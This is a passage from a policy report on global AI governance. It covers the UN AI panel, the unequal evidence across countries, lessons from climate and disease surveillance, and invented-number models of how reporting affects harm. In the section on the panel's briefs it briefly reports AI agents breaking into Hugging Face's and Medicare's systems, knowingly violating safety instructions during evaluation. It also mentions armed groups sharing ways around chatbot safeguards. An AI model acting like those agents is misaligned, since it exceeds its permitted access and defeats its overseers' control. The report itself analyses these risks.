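The UN Panel presented its findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The event was to bring together governments, technology companies, academics and civil society, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The United Nations says all member states receive the UN Panel's assessments at the same time, so that they can take part whatever their level of technology.

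Many governments had not had such an opportunity before. The Panel cites a 2025 count by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, in which 118 countries, about three fifths of the UN's membership, were not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. Most of them were in the Global South. Fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. The count predates the Geneva meeting and describes the situation the Dialogue was meant to change.

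More seats for developing countries would partly address the Pakistani and South African speakers' concerns about who writes the standards and whose conditions they reflect. But more seats will not be enough if Costa Rica's science minister is right about a harder problem, that evidence is concentrated where the AI infrastructure is.

The minister's argument is convincing for tests of unreleased models and for data on how people use chatbots, because developers control both. It is less convincing for effects on jobs. Denmark's evidence on chatbots and wages came from official records and a survey rather than large computing clusters, so a country that cannot afford to build AI could still do much to measure AI's effects on its people.

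The Dialogue could also influence what the UN Panel studies, since the Panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states. Governments with little data could ask for a brief that sets out, region by region, what researchers have measured and what they have not. Such a brief would stay within the Panel's mandate to analyse existing research. The launch announcement of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promises a first comprehensive report in 2027, so a request could still affect it.

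### Two briefs since July

The UN Panel has published two thematic briefs since the preliminary report. The first, on 21 September, concerned AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that the incident combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The UN Panel found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

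The evidence for that brief came from an incident at an American developer, but the geographic imbalance matters little here. If current training methods produce agents that knowingly violate safety instructions, the problem will arise in any country that uses them. The brief warns that a local failure could spread across borders. To learn more about the problem, assessors need better access to developers' records rather than evidence from more countries.

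The second brief, in November, was about how countries can build their own AI capacity, and it addressed uneven evidence much more directly. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network, says that test sets made with native speakers let countries check how systems perform in their own languages. The UN Panel also advises governments to test models in local languages, including dialects, before public services use them, according to Boechat (2026) in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*.

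Even this brief had to rely partly on evidence from rich countries. Boechat cites figures showing that 83% of OECD members, most of which are rich, have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. These figures show that oversight is patchy even in rich countries, but a ministry in Dakar cannot learn from them how its neighbours are doing.

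Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN Panel considers data the part of AI capacity with the highest reuse value and the least investment. For example, a collection of medical terms in Tigrinya could help developers train one translation system and testers check the next. Computer chips also serve many users, but they wear out and become obsolete.

The day after Xinhua's report, governments met in Barbados for a special summit on AI safety. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. The summit also called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more openness about serious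 incidents and near misses, and wanted member states to develop a global framework within a year.

Shared chips would help a regional testing institute, but they would not produce prompts in Hausa or records from clinics. Donors may prefer chips because they can count them and deliver them by a fixed date. If a regional pool cost $20 million (an invented figure), setting aside 5% would provide $1 million for data. At the $15 per interview assumed earlier for surveys of AI harm, that would pay for about 67,000 interviews, enough for national samples of 4,200 people in 15 countries.

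### The case for a narrower expert body

Some of the arguments for a smaller, more specialised body are strong. Few people can judge a developer's safety tests, and their nationality should not affect what they conclude about the model itself. A small group could also get security clearances and confidential test results more easily. A company might show five people unpatched software flaws that it would not show to 40 people from dozens of countries.

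Political influence is another concern. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to remain credible. Oweke warns that bodies which fail to balance the two lose authority. A body whose members need the General Assembly's approval is clearly more open to political pressure than one appointed by scientists, though Oweke does not conclude that the UN should have chosen a narrower group.

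The preliminary report also contains mistakes that specialists might have caught, such as its misreading of the American and Danish job studies and its weak support for the claim about unsafe outputs in low-resource languages. These are errors of analysis, which a member's knowledge of Senegal or Chile would not necessarily have prevented.

They may have more to do with the breadth of the report than with who wrote it. The panel's 40 members covered seven domains, fewer than six people per domain on average, and had less than four months between their first meeting and publication. The *International AI Safety Report* had more than twice as many experts for a narrower subject. Forty specialists from California and London would have had the same problem covering child safety, farming and the labour market in one short report, and they would have been less likely to notice gaps in the evidence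 on farming.

A narrower body is also less useful to governments that do not already trust it. A finding that a popular model is unsafe could cost a ministry money and annoy a powerful supplier, so the ministry may want to know that someone familiar with its circumstances had a chance to question the evidence. This matters most when the assessors cannot publish all their data, because outsiders must take part of the result on trust.

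The UN Panel could keep its broad membership and still get many of the benefits of specialisation by choosing small teams for individual briefs. A brief on AI agents needs people who can read training logs and persuade a developer to share them, while a brief on automated lending in India needs someone who knows why an applicant might write an initial instead of a surname.

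## How climate science and disease surveillance dealt with uneven evidence

Climate scientists and epidemiologists also know far more about some countries than others, and they have measured the effects of this imbalance more carefully than AI researchers have. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies established in 1988, summarises existing research much as the UN's AI panel does, so it too struggles to describe harm that nobody has studied. These fields offer strong evidence on whether gaps in knowledge distort the picture of where harm occurs, fairly good evidence on whether they delay the discovery of new dangers, and much thinner evidence on whether that delay makes the harm worse.

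### A map of about 100,000 climate studies

Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, set out to find where researchers had studied the effects of climate on people and nature. Their search of two bibliographic databases returned about 600,000 publications, too many to read, so they automated most of the work:

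1. They read 2,373 abstracts and marked those that dealt with observed effects, such as changes in rivers, wildlife or deaths from heart disease.
2. They trained a language model on these examples and on studies the IPCC had already cited. The model picked out about 102,000 relevant publications, with a range of uncertainty from 64,000 to 164,000.
3. Another program found the place names in each title and abstract and assigned the study to squares on a grid of the world. A study of a whole continent added only a small fraction to each square.
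4. They laid this over a second map, which showed where human influence could explain at least part of the change in temperature or rainfall since 1951.

The second map comes from weather records and climate models, so it does not depend on whether anyone has studied the effects. Researchers can therefore find places where the climate has changed but the consequences have hardly been studied.

| People living where human influence has changed the climate and there are... | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
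|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 studies per square | 23% | 3% |
| 5 or more studies per square | 50% | 88% |
| 20 or more studies per square (included in the row above) | 17% | 81% |

Callaghan and colleagues conclude that the places in the first row lack research rather than effects, which fits satellite observations. The table counts people rather than land, so the blanks on the map in Siberia and the Sahara, where few people live, cannot explain the difference it shows.

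The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because studies in French or Portuguese could fill some African squares. Callaghan and colleagues suggest adding research in languages other than English. The language model also made mistakes, and nobody checked the quality of the studies it selected.

The method cannot reveal a gap in places where the researchers could not attribute a change in climate to human influence. The first two rows leave out the people who live in these places, who make up 27% of the population in low-income countries and 9% in high-income ones. In parts of central Africa, a lack of weather data may be one reason attribution was not possible. These areas also have few studies of effects, so both maps are blank there.

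Disaster records have a similar problem. The largest international disaster database lists only two heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa since the start of the twentieth century, with 71 deaths, according to a Carbon Brief guest post. Climate research shows that heatwaves are common there, so the database is missing most of them.

A comparable map for AI could lay field studies over estimates of how many people use it, which would show the countries with many users and no studies. But AI hazard has no agreed unit of measurement, as temperature does, and the number of users is a poor substitute because a million people asking for recipes are at less risk than a thousand asking about doses of medicine. The usage estimates are also weakest in sub-Saharan Africa. Companies that run chatbots on their own servers can usually tell which country a user is in, so they could supply much of the missing data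 without anyone having to build the equivalent of weather stations.

### How the IPCC labels limited evidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks IPCC authors to rate the evidence for each main finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between studies or experts as low, medium or high. From these ratings they may derive a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. They also have to explain in the text how they reached their judgement. The IPCC's sixth assessment, completed in 2023, still used this approach.

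Probability has a separate scale, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. The guidance forbids authors to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know the probability, because that phrase means an estimate of between 33% and 66%. If they cannot say whether a quantity is rising or falling, they should describe the evidence and the agreement without giving a level of confidence.

The IPCC made this distinction on its 2021 maps of extreme weather. Striped hexagons mark regions with conflicting evidence, and grey ones mark regions with too little data or literature to assess. On the map of heavy rainfall, seven of the nine African regions were grey, according to *UN climate report comprehensive, but regional gaps persist* (2021). If the maps had used a single colour for "no clear trend", readers could not have told regions where the evidence conflicts from regions that researchers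 had barely studied.

The confidence scale can still mislead readers. CDKN (2022), a network that explains climate research to policymakers, points out that "low confidence" can mean low agreement, limited evidence or both, and that findings about Africa may get this label because there is little research. A minister who reads quickly could take low confidence in a danger to mean that the danger is small. It helps to report agreement and evidence separately, as the IPCC's 2022 chapter on Africa does when it describes the threat to livestock as "high agreement, low evidence".

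The UN's AI panel could adopt this system with little extra work. For example, its entry on jobs could mark the evidence from the United States and Denmark as disputed and the evidence on informal work in Africa as limited.

Labels do not supply missing data, however. Research on Africa received 3.8% of the world's climate research funding from 1990 to 2020, or $1.26 billion, according to an estimate in the IPCC's Africa chapter. Institutions in Europe and the United States got 78% of that money, while African institutions got 14.5%, or about $183 million. About 5% of the studies on Callaghan and colleagues' map mention a place in Africa, although the continent has about 17% of the world's people. The IPCC chapter therefore relies partly on global studies that use data mostly from elsewhere, and it warns that such studies may be unable to show whether African countries are more vulnerable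 than average.

The IPCC has also recruited more authors from poorer countries. It appointed 664 experts for its seventh assessment, 51% of them from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 44% for the previous one (IPCC, 2025). Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that half of the authors are citizens of Global South countries, while 42%, a record, work at institutions there. Only about 70 authors, or 11%, work in Africa.

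By that measure, Africa has a smaller share of the IPCC's authors than of the seats on the UN's AI panel, but the IPCC does more than the panel to mark where African evidence is missing. It cannot supply that evidence itself, because its authors "can only use and assess the available literature", as Paola Arias, a Colombian scientist who helped to design the 2021 maps, told the news agency AFP.

### Outbreak maps corrected for reporting effort

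Epidemiologists have tried to correct their maps for uneven reporting. In *Global hotspots and correlates of emerging zoonotic diseases*, Allen, Murray and colleagues (2017) studied where new diseases had passed from wild animals to people. The published record favours places with many researchers, so the team estimated reporting effort by counting how often biomedical papers mentioned each place.

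The model compared places where a disease had emerged with a sample of other places to find features that distinguished them. The uncorrected version drew this sample evenly from all land, so a city where a disease had emerged was compared mostly with empty countryside. The corrected version drew more of the sample from places with high reporting effort, so that well-studied cities were compared with other well-studied places.

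Before the correction, urban land was by far the best predictor, accounting for about 31% of the model's predictive power. In the corrected model, no feature accounted for more than 8%, and the leading ones included tropical forest, population density, climate and the number of mammal species. The estimated risk shifted towards the tropics, though large cities in Europe, Asia and the Americas stayed near the top of the scale.

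The corrected map is still rough, scoring 0.64 on a test where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It may also correct too much, because diseases could actually emerge more often in cities, as well as being noticed more often by doctors there. Allen and colleagues did not try to fully separate the two effects.

A larger study, *The anthropogenic fingerprint on emerging infectious diseases* (Gibb, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), assembled 58,319 records of outbreaks of 32 diseases and found that detection and reporting were the main reason for the apparent hotspots. Before the study corrected for this, outbreaks seemed more common in less socially vulnerable communities. Reporting fell by a median of 32% for each extra hour of travel to a health facility. If that rate holds over longer distances, an outbreak three hours from a facility is 31% as likely to be recorded as one next to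 a facility (0.68³).

Gibb and colleagues also found that the causes of outbreaks differ widely between diseases, so a single map of general risk may be of limited use for prevention. The same is probably true of AI, because whatever makes deepfake scams common in a country is unlikely to explain errors in medical translation.

AI researchers could try a similar correction for incident databases, whose low African counts partly reflect where journalists work. But Allen and colleagues could estimate the risk in a poorly studied forest because researchers had studied other forests well. Nobody has monitored AI closely in even a few rural clinics, so a model would have almost nothing to extrapolate from. Laboratories in Kampala and Boston can also confirm a case of Ebola by the same test, whereas AI databases have no agreed definition of an incident, so a fake celebrity photo may count in one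 but not in another. Researchers could avoid this problem by counting one narrow harm, such as a prescription with the wrong drug name, in a few places of each kind.

### How sequencing affected the detection of variants

During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories looked for new variants by *sequencing*, which means reading the virus's genetic code from patients' samples. *Global disparities in SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance* (Brito, Semenova and colleagues, 2022) compared 189 countries over the first two years of the pandemic. High-income countries sequenced 3.53% of their recorded cases, and all the others together sequenced 0.35%. About a quarter of the genomes from high-income countries reached a public database within 21 days of the sample being collected, compared with 5% of those from other countries. In low-income countries, the median delay rose from 71 days in the first year to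 109 in the second.

To find out how much the number and speed of sequencing results mattered, Brito and colleagues took data from Denmark, which had sequenced an unusually large share of its cases, and simulated having fewer or slower results.

| Share of cases sequenced | Time from sample to published genome | Chance of finding a variant before it reached 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 days | 100% |
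| 0.5% | 21 days | 34% |
| 0.05% | 7 days | 4% |
| 0.05% | 35 days | 2% |

Coverage had a larger effect than speed. At the lowest level of sequencing, getting results four weeks sooner raised the chance of early detection by only two percentage points. These findings come from simulations with random samples, and the chance of early detection falls when all the samples come from one region, such as the capital.

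Whether a country notices a variant at all in a given week depends on the number of genomes it sequences, and hardly at all on its population:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−number of genomes × variant's share of cases)

Low-income countries sequenced an average of about 10 genomes a week, counting only weeks when they sequenced any. This gave them a 40% chance of finding a variant that made up 5% of cases. High-income countries averaged about 1,700 a week and were practically certain to find it. A country needs to sequence about 300 genomes a week to have a 95% chance of finding a variant that makes up 1% of cases.

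Sequencing more samples cannot make up for testing too few patients. *SARS-CoV-2 diagnostic testing rates determine the sensitivity of genomic surveillance programs* simulated epidemics in a typical low- or middle-income country. In the simulations, low testing rates and uneven sampling delayed the detection of variants by weeks to months, even when laboratories sequenced a larger share of their samples.

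National income also did not determine which countries found new variants. Scientists in Brazil, India and South Africa were the first to detect four of the main ones, so a middle-income country with a good surveillance programme can be the one that warns the rest of the world.

The formula also works for AI. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is better placed to use it than any health ministry, because the company already handles every conversation, while no ministry has a sample from every patient. If a dangerous error occurs in 1% of medical conversations in Hausa, reviewing 300 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors, reviewing 600 gives the same chance.

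But the company has to look for Hausa deliberately. If one conversation in 10,000 is a medical one in Hausa (an invented figure), a random sample would need to include 3 million conversations to yield 300 such cases. The reviewers would see only the text, so they could not tell whether a patient had acted on it. They also could not sample conversations with downloaded models.

### Whether late detection led to more harm

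The history of Ebola suggests that gaps in disease surveillance delayed warnings of outbreaks. *The geography of waiting* describes an outbreak in Uganda that officials confirmed on 20 September 2022, about six weeks after the first known patient fell ill. Of 43 early patients, 26 had first gone to private clinics with poor links to the national surveillance system. The outbreak eventually caused 164 confirmed or probable cases. In West Africa in 2013 and 2014, the virus spread for almost three months before the World Health Organization (WHO) heard of it, and by then it had reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. Neither case shows how many people would have lived if the warning had come sooner.

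*Association between delayed outbreak identification and SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality*, a study of care homes in Ontario, Canada, found that residents had roughly three times the odds of infection when a home identified its outbreak late, after adjustment for other factors. In the study's simulation, identifying every outbreak early would have reduced deaths in 2020 by 31%, from 2,219 to 1,522. Homes that identified outbreaks late may also have been worse at controlling infection, in which case earlier identification alone would have prevented fewer deaths. The study covers one rich province, so it supports the link between delay and death but does not show that unequal monitoring between countries has the same effect.

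Early detection also achieves little if nobody responds. *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* examined 76 outbreaks. Detection typically came five days after the first patient's symptoms began, and a response came ten days after they began. Detection never took longer than 29 days, but the longest delays to investigation or response were 70 to 84 days, in Uganda, Chad and Yemen, so most of the delay in those outbreaks came after detection.

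Climate research provides less evidence on whether people in poorly studied places suffer more because of the lack of studies. Callaghan and colleagues did not test this. The IPCC's Africa chapter states with very high confidence that unequal research funding can reduce Africa's capacity to adapt, but it does not estimate by how much.

Disease is also a poor guide to how quickly harm from AI builds up. An outbreak that doubles every two weeks is eight times as large after six weeks, but a translation tool that makes one dangerous error a day still makes one a day. A developer can also correct a model on its own servers for every user at once, wherever the first report came from, which nobody can do with a virus. The comparison fits better when people copy methods from one another, as armed groups do with ways around a chatbot's safeguards. It also fits downloaded models better, because the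 developer cannot force anyone to install the corrected version.

### What South Africa's warning about Omicron cost

In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa detected the Omicron variant. South Africa published what it knew within days, as it had for the earlier Beta variant, which helped the WHO and other countries prepare, according to *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments*.

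Other governments responded with travel bans, beginning with Britain. On 26 November the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in any of eight southern African countries. According to *SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.529 (Omicron) Variant*, an account from the US health authorities, the ban was meant to slow Omicron's arrival while the country strengthened its own precautions.

The bans gained little time, if any. *Omicron*, a paper on the lessons of the discovery, reports that the variant was already dominant in Britain by 15 December, when the country lifted its ban. Southern Africa meanwhile suffered severe economic losses, especially in tourism. *The End of the Beginning?* adds that patients in the region were often the last to get the vaccines that manufacturers had adapted to Omicron with the help of the early data.

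Critics warned at the time that the bans would discourage other countries from reporting. It is hard to know whether they did, because outsiders rarely learn of reports that governments choose not to make. Brito and colleagues list stigma, concern about effects on travel, and scientists' worry that rivals would publish their findings first among the reasons for late reports of variants. *Global landscape of SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance and data sharing* found that 37% of the countries that reported on variants had publicly shared less than half of their sequences of the most worrying variants, though a shortage of staff could also explain that.

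Invented figures can illustrate the incentive problem. Suppose an early report saves the reporting country $100 million in health costs and the rest of the world $5 billion, but the resulting travel bans cost the reporting country $500 million. The world gains a net $4.6 billion, but the reporting country loses $400 million. The other countries could cover that loss with 8% of their $5 billion gain.

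With AI, the party that reports a harm may also have caused it. When OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, the criticism and the plans for a new regulator were directed at OpenAI, whose agent had broken in. South Africa, by contrast, had done nothing wrong. A hospital in Tigray that reported dangerous translations would be in South Africa's position, especially if the developer responded by switching off Tigrinya, which could be cheaper than fixing it when the language has few paying users. The hospital would then lose a tool that is useful for everything except prescriptions, and the next hospital to find a problem might not report it.

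Because the developer controls the service centrally, this is easier to avoid than a travel ban. The developer could block only the faulty medical terms, keep the rest of the service running and commit to a repair date. It could also pay the hospital for the report, as many software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws.

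## Whether uneven knowledge raises the world's total exposure

A gap in knowledge, whether about one hospital or a whole country, raises the world's total exposure only if it lets a hazard last longer or reach more people than it otherwise would. If it does neither, it only hides who is harmed. For example, the report from the hospital in Tigray protects very few people if a clinic in Boston would have reported the same fault a week later, but it could protect thousands if nobody else would have noticed for years. How much a developer should pay the hospital for the report depends on how many people it protects.

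A call for more evidence from poor countries can mean that knowing less about some countries raises the world's total exposure, so extra monitoring there would lower it. It can also mean that existing monitoring is in the wrong places, so moving some of it from Chicago to Niamey would lower total exposure without extra money. Adding monitoring is easier to defend because new evidence seldom makes anyone less safe, whereas moving it would mean that people in Chicago discover some faults later. Someone can therefore consistently support more monitoring in Niamey while opposing its removal from Chicago.

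### A fault that the developer corrects after 20 reports

A simple model with invented numbers shows how slow detection adds to exposure. In it, a chatbot has 100 million users and a fault that harms 5 of every million users a month, or 500 people. The developer corrects the fault after receiving 20 reports.

If 0.2% of the harms lead to a report, the developer receives one report a month and corrects the fault after 20 months, by which time it has harmed 10,000 people. If 10% lead to a report, the developer receives 50 a month and corrects the fault after about 12 days, by which time it has harmed 200 people.

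One can express the exposure in *user-months*, where one user-month means one person using the faulty system for a month. Poor recording leads to 2 billion user-months of exposure (100 million × 20) and good recording to 40 million (100 million × 0.4). In general:

months until correction = reports needed / (users × harm rate × recording probability)

people harmed = reports needed / recording probability

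The second formula does not include the number of users. With half as many users, the fault harms half as many people each month, but reports take twice as long to arrive, so the total harm stays the same. A small group of users is therefore no safer in this model than a large one, unless something other than reports ends the fault.

Reports would arrive less regularly than this. At an average of one a month, the twentieth would usually come between 12 and 30 months after the first harm. A developer might also act on a single convincing report, in which case the fault would harm 500 people where recording is poor and 10 where it is good, still a fiftyfold difference.

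Repairs take time too. If the developer needs two months to correct the fault after the twentieth report, the totals rise to 11,000 and 1,200. The ratio drops from 50 to about 9, but good recording still spares 9,800 people, as many as before.

### When poor local monitoring matters

In reality, some of the users live in countries with good monitoring. Suppose that 80 million do, and that 10% of harms there lead to a report. The other 20 million live in countries where only 0.2% of harms do. The table shows how much would change if the reporting rate in the poorly monitored countries also rose to 10%. All figures are again invented.

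| Kind of fault | Recording in the poorly monitored countries | Months until correction | People harmed | User-months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects all users | 0.2% | 0.5 | 249 | 50 million |
| Affects all users | 10% | 0.4 | 200 | 40 million |
| Appears only in a language of the poorly monitored countries | 0.2% | 100 | 10,000 | 2 billion |
| Appears only in a language of the poorly monitored countries | 10% | 2 | 200 | 40 million |
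| Starts in the poorly monitored countries and spreads | 0.2% | 4.2 | 1,833 | 367 million |
| Starts in the poorly monitored countries and spreads | 10% | 1.5 | 200 | 40 million |
| Affects all users, and nobody corrects it for two years | Either | None | 12,000 | 2.4 billion |

When a fault affects everyone, poor local monitoring hardly matters. The well-monitored countries supply 40 of the 40.2 reports a month, and the correction protects users everywhere. In the invented mistranslation example from Chicago and Niger, if the developer acted on the Chicago record, the next patient in Niger would get the right wording, even though assessors would still not know about the first patient there.

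In an unmonitored language with a reporting rate of 0.2%, the 20 reports would take more than eight years to arrive, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. If the replacement came after two years and did not have the fault, 2,400 people would have been harmed. That is far fewer than the 10,000 harmed if the model stayed in use until the 20th report, but still 12 times as many as with good monitoring. But the new model might learn the same error from the same text.

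In the table, the spreading fault is assumed to expose 20 million people in the first month, with the number doubling every month. During the first four months, all of them live in poorly monitored countries. In the fifth, half live in well-monitored countries, where people report enough cases within about six days to trigger a correction. But the fault harms 1,500 people before it reaches those countries. The fault spreads like an epidemic, so this case fits scams and ways around safeguards better than translation errors.

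Better records don't reduce total exposure if nobody acts on them. This was largely the case with the scam centres, because officials knew about them for years before acting. Even if nobody corrects the fault, records could still help if users responded to them. If half of the 100 million users gave up the faulty feature after two months, exposure over two years would fall from 2.4 billion to 1.3 billion user-months.

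Uneven knowledge raises the world's total exposure most when a fault appears mainly in places where few people would record it, and when someone would correct it if they knew about it.

### Moving monitoring without adding any

Whether spreading the same amount of monitoring more evenly would help depends on whether countries share the same faults. The next table compares the number of people harmed by a single fault that all countries share with the number harmed by two separate faults, one found only in well-monitored countries and the other only in poorly monitored ones. It assumes that raising the recording probability by one percentage point costs the same everywhere.

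| Recording in well-monitored and poorly monitored countries | Harmed by two local faults | Harmed by one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 0.2% | 10,200 | 249 |
| 9% and 1.2% | 1,889 | 269 |
| 5.1% and 5.1% | 784 | 392 |

When faults are local, moving one percentage point of monitoring from the better-monitored place to the less-monitored one prevents more than 80% of the harm, because monitoring has diminishing returns. A rise from 0.2% to 1.2% cuts the time to correction to a sixth of what it was, while a fall from 10% to 9% lengthens it by only a ninth.

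When a fault is shared, the same move does little damage, because a report from anywhere protects everyone. It is then best to collect reports where they are most plentiful or cheapest to gather. This argument for concentrating collection is strongest for dangers in the model itself.

The effect on the world's total exposure depends on how common shared faults are relative to pairs of local faults, a ratio nobody has measured. Moving one point spares about 8,300 people for each pair of local faults and harms 20 more for each shared fault, so it is worthwhile unless shared faults are over 400 times as common as pairs of local faults. That threshold overstates the case for spreading because it assumes a local fault can last eight years. If the developer replaces the model after two years, the move spares only about 710 people per pair, and the threshold falls to about 35.

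The assumption about cost is also doubtful, because recording harm is probably more expensive where there are few reporters and no regulator to receive complaints. Suppose it costs ten times as much, so that lowering the recording probability by one percentage point in the well-monitored countries raises it by only a tenth of a point in the others. With probabilities of 9% and 0.3%, the two local faults harm about 6,900 people, still fewer than 10,200. But if the developer replaces the model after two years, a 0.3% probability produces only about seven reports in that time, too few to trigger a correction. The move then harms 22 more people in the well-monitored countries and protects nobody in the others.

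Returns on monitoring do not begin to diminish until there is enough of it to make somebody act, so a funder with a small budget would probably do better to monitor two or three neglected languages properly than to spend a little on each of thirty.

### Dependence on foreign developers

Whether the real world resembles the bad rows of the first table depends largely on who can correct a fault. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. Such a country has to persuade a foreign company to correct the fault, and it needs evidence to do so.

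The evidence also has to reach people who can act on it. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, report that large technology companies' regional offices tend to handle sales and daily operations, while the teams responsible for trustworthy AI are at headquarters, often in the United States. A person in Nairobi who complains about a harmful output may therefore reach a sympathetic employee who has no way to fix it. In the model, if half of all reports end like this, people have to send 40 reports before the developer receives 20, and the number of people harmed doubles.

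Some faults appear only in particular places. Anthony and colleagues give the example of Tanzania, where more than 95% of roads are partly paved dirt roads. The government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair, but existing algorithms had learned from smooth roads in the United States and Europe. Reports from those places would not have revealed this problem. Without waiting for a foreign developer, the government and a group of scientists labelled data from local roads by hand and trained a new algorithm from scratch. Few governments could do the same for a chatbot.

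The Panel notes that local developers can adapt models that anyone can download, and that the producer cannot revoke access to them. A ministry with skilled staff could therefore correct a fault itself. But where nobody has the skill to repair a local copy, a fault may last longer than it would in a chatbot that runs on the producer's servers.

### Weak institutions and high trust

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that the effects of advanced AI are likely to fall disproportionately on countries with long-standing weaknesses: fragile state institutions, economies that depend on cheap labour and exports, recurring armed conflict, high trust in technology, and cultures that already have little influence abroad. They were writing about systems that would match or surpass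 people at economically valuable tasks, and expected such systems within five to ten years.

Abungu and colleagues also doubt that these countries could protect themselves through domestic measures. People can get around a national block on a chatbot with a virtual private network, which disguises their location. A government trying to restrict the computing behind the chatbot would struggle to identify the right data centres, which might be in another country. As of December 2024, the researchers knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society. The claim covers more than 130 countries, so there may have been exceptions, but it suggests that a complaint would rarely have led to an investigation.

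Weak institutions mostly increase vulnerability rather than exposure. Someone whom the police have tracked with facial recognition suffers more if the courts are too corrupt to help, but the corruption does not itself increase the number of people tracked. Weak institutions raise total exposure only when they allow a hazard to last longer or reach further. For example, a government that no court can restrain may keep a faulty surveillance system running for years.

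Weak institutions also make monitoring less useful. If no regulator will act on a record and the developer ignores it, the probability of recording has no effect (last row of the first table). An assessor therefore cannot conclude that better monitoring would prevent a great deal of harm just because countries lack both monitoring and the capacity to respond. Abungu and colleagues instead propose that these countries form coalitions and press the leading AI companies and Western governments while the technology is still in development.

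High trust could matter more directly, because users who trust a chatbot are probably less likely to notice an error and report it. But the evidence conflicts. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in the Global North did. Anthony and colleagues cite the 2021 World Risk Poll, in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. Both findings may be right, since none of the four countries is among the poorest, and Abungu and colleagues do not count China as part of the Global South. The results from those four countries are weak evidence about trust in Niger or Malawi.

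### Harm that crosses borders

Local faults can also reach rich countries. Iradukunda points out that many speakers of African languages live outside Africa and could exploit the same weak safeguards there. Early reports from Mali would then protect people in France as well. Iradukunda suggests sharing such reports through the international network of safety institutes and through agreements with individual institutes.

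Adan makes a related argument in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published before the 2023 Bletchley summit. For some dangers, one country's failure is enough to defeat everyone else's precautions. If one government fails to prevent the publication of software that helps design biological weapons, people anywhere can download it. Building such software takes comparatively little computing power, so many countries may already have the means to do it.

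Adan's argument is about who should take part in negotiations, and it applies only partly to who should collect evidence. A treaty needs a government's consent, while a developer can correct a chatbot in Chad without asking anyone there. But a government is unlikely to restrict a dangerous tool if it does not know that its own universities are building one. That lack of local knowledge could raise exposure for the whole world, even if the country itself used very little AI.

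### Lower use and lower exposure

The simplest counterargument is that people cannot suffer from a chatbot they do not use. Microsoft estimates that working-age people in the Global South use generative AI at little more than half the rate of those in the Global North. If poorly monitored countries have few of the users, poor monitoring there should add little to the world's exposure.

This is partly right. In the model, fewer users do not mean fewer people harmed, because the reports arrive more slowly. But that result holds only if the fault lasts until enough people report it. In a language with only 1 million users, the invented fault would harm 5 people a month. At a recording probability of 0.2%, the twentieth report would take about 167 years, so the fault would end when the AI model was replaced. If that happened after two years, the fault would have harmed 120 people. Low use therefore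 limits the damage when AI models change often, and a developer could reasonably deal first with a fault that harms 500 people a month.

However, a large population can have many users even if its rate of use is low. The Global South probably has about two thirds of all users, though many of these are in China. A hundred languages with a million users each would also have 100 million users in total. Separate faults in all of these languages could together harm 12,000 people in two years, though no single fault would look important to the developer.

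AI can also harm people who never use it. Abungu and colleagues expect companies in rich countries to automate some of the services they now buy from poorer ones, such as telemarketing and computer support. They also consider a similar objection about war, that armed groups in poor countries lack the knowledge and computing power to use advanced AI weapons. They answer that foreign governments could supply the weapons, as several are accused of doing with drones in Sudan, and that smuggling, adapted commercial products and falling prices could also make them available. These routes are plausible, but they are not evidence of how many weapons would arrive.

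### Risks that begin with frontier developers

The other main argument is that the worst risks come from very few places. Adan presents this view fairly but disagrees with it. Most of the leading AI companies are in a few countries, so if those countries agreed on responsible policies, they might prevent much of the global risk for the time being. A small group can reach agreement faster, and its rules may later spread. The European Union's data protection law influenced legislation around the world, and a minimum tax on companies, first discussed in the OECD and the G20, eventually involved more than 130 countries.

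This argument is strong for evidence about catastrophic risks, because much of that evidence is in developers' own records and fixing a problem before release protects every country. Of the six dangers that Abungu and colleagues describe, mass death from an AI system that pursues the wrong goals depends least on local weaknesses. Giving more money to testers with access to the leading developers would probably reduce that danger more than spending the same amount on incident records in 50 countries.

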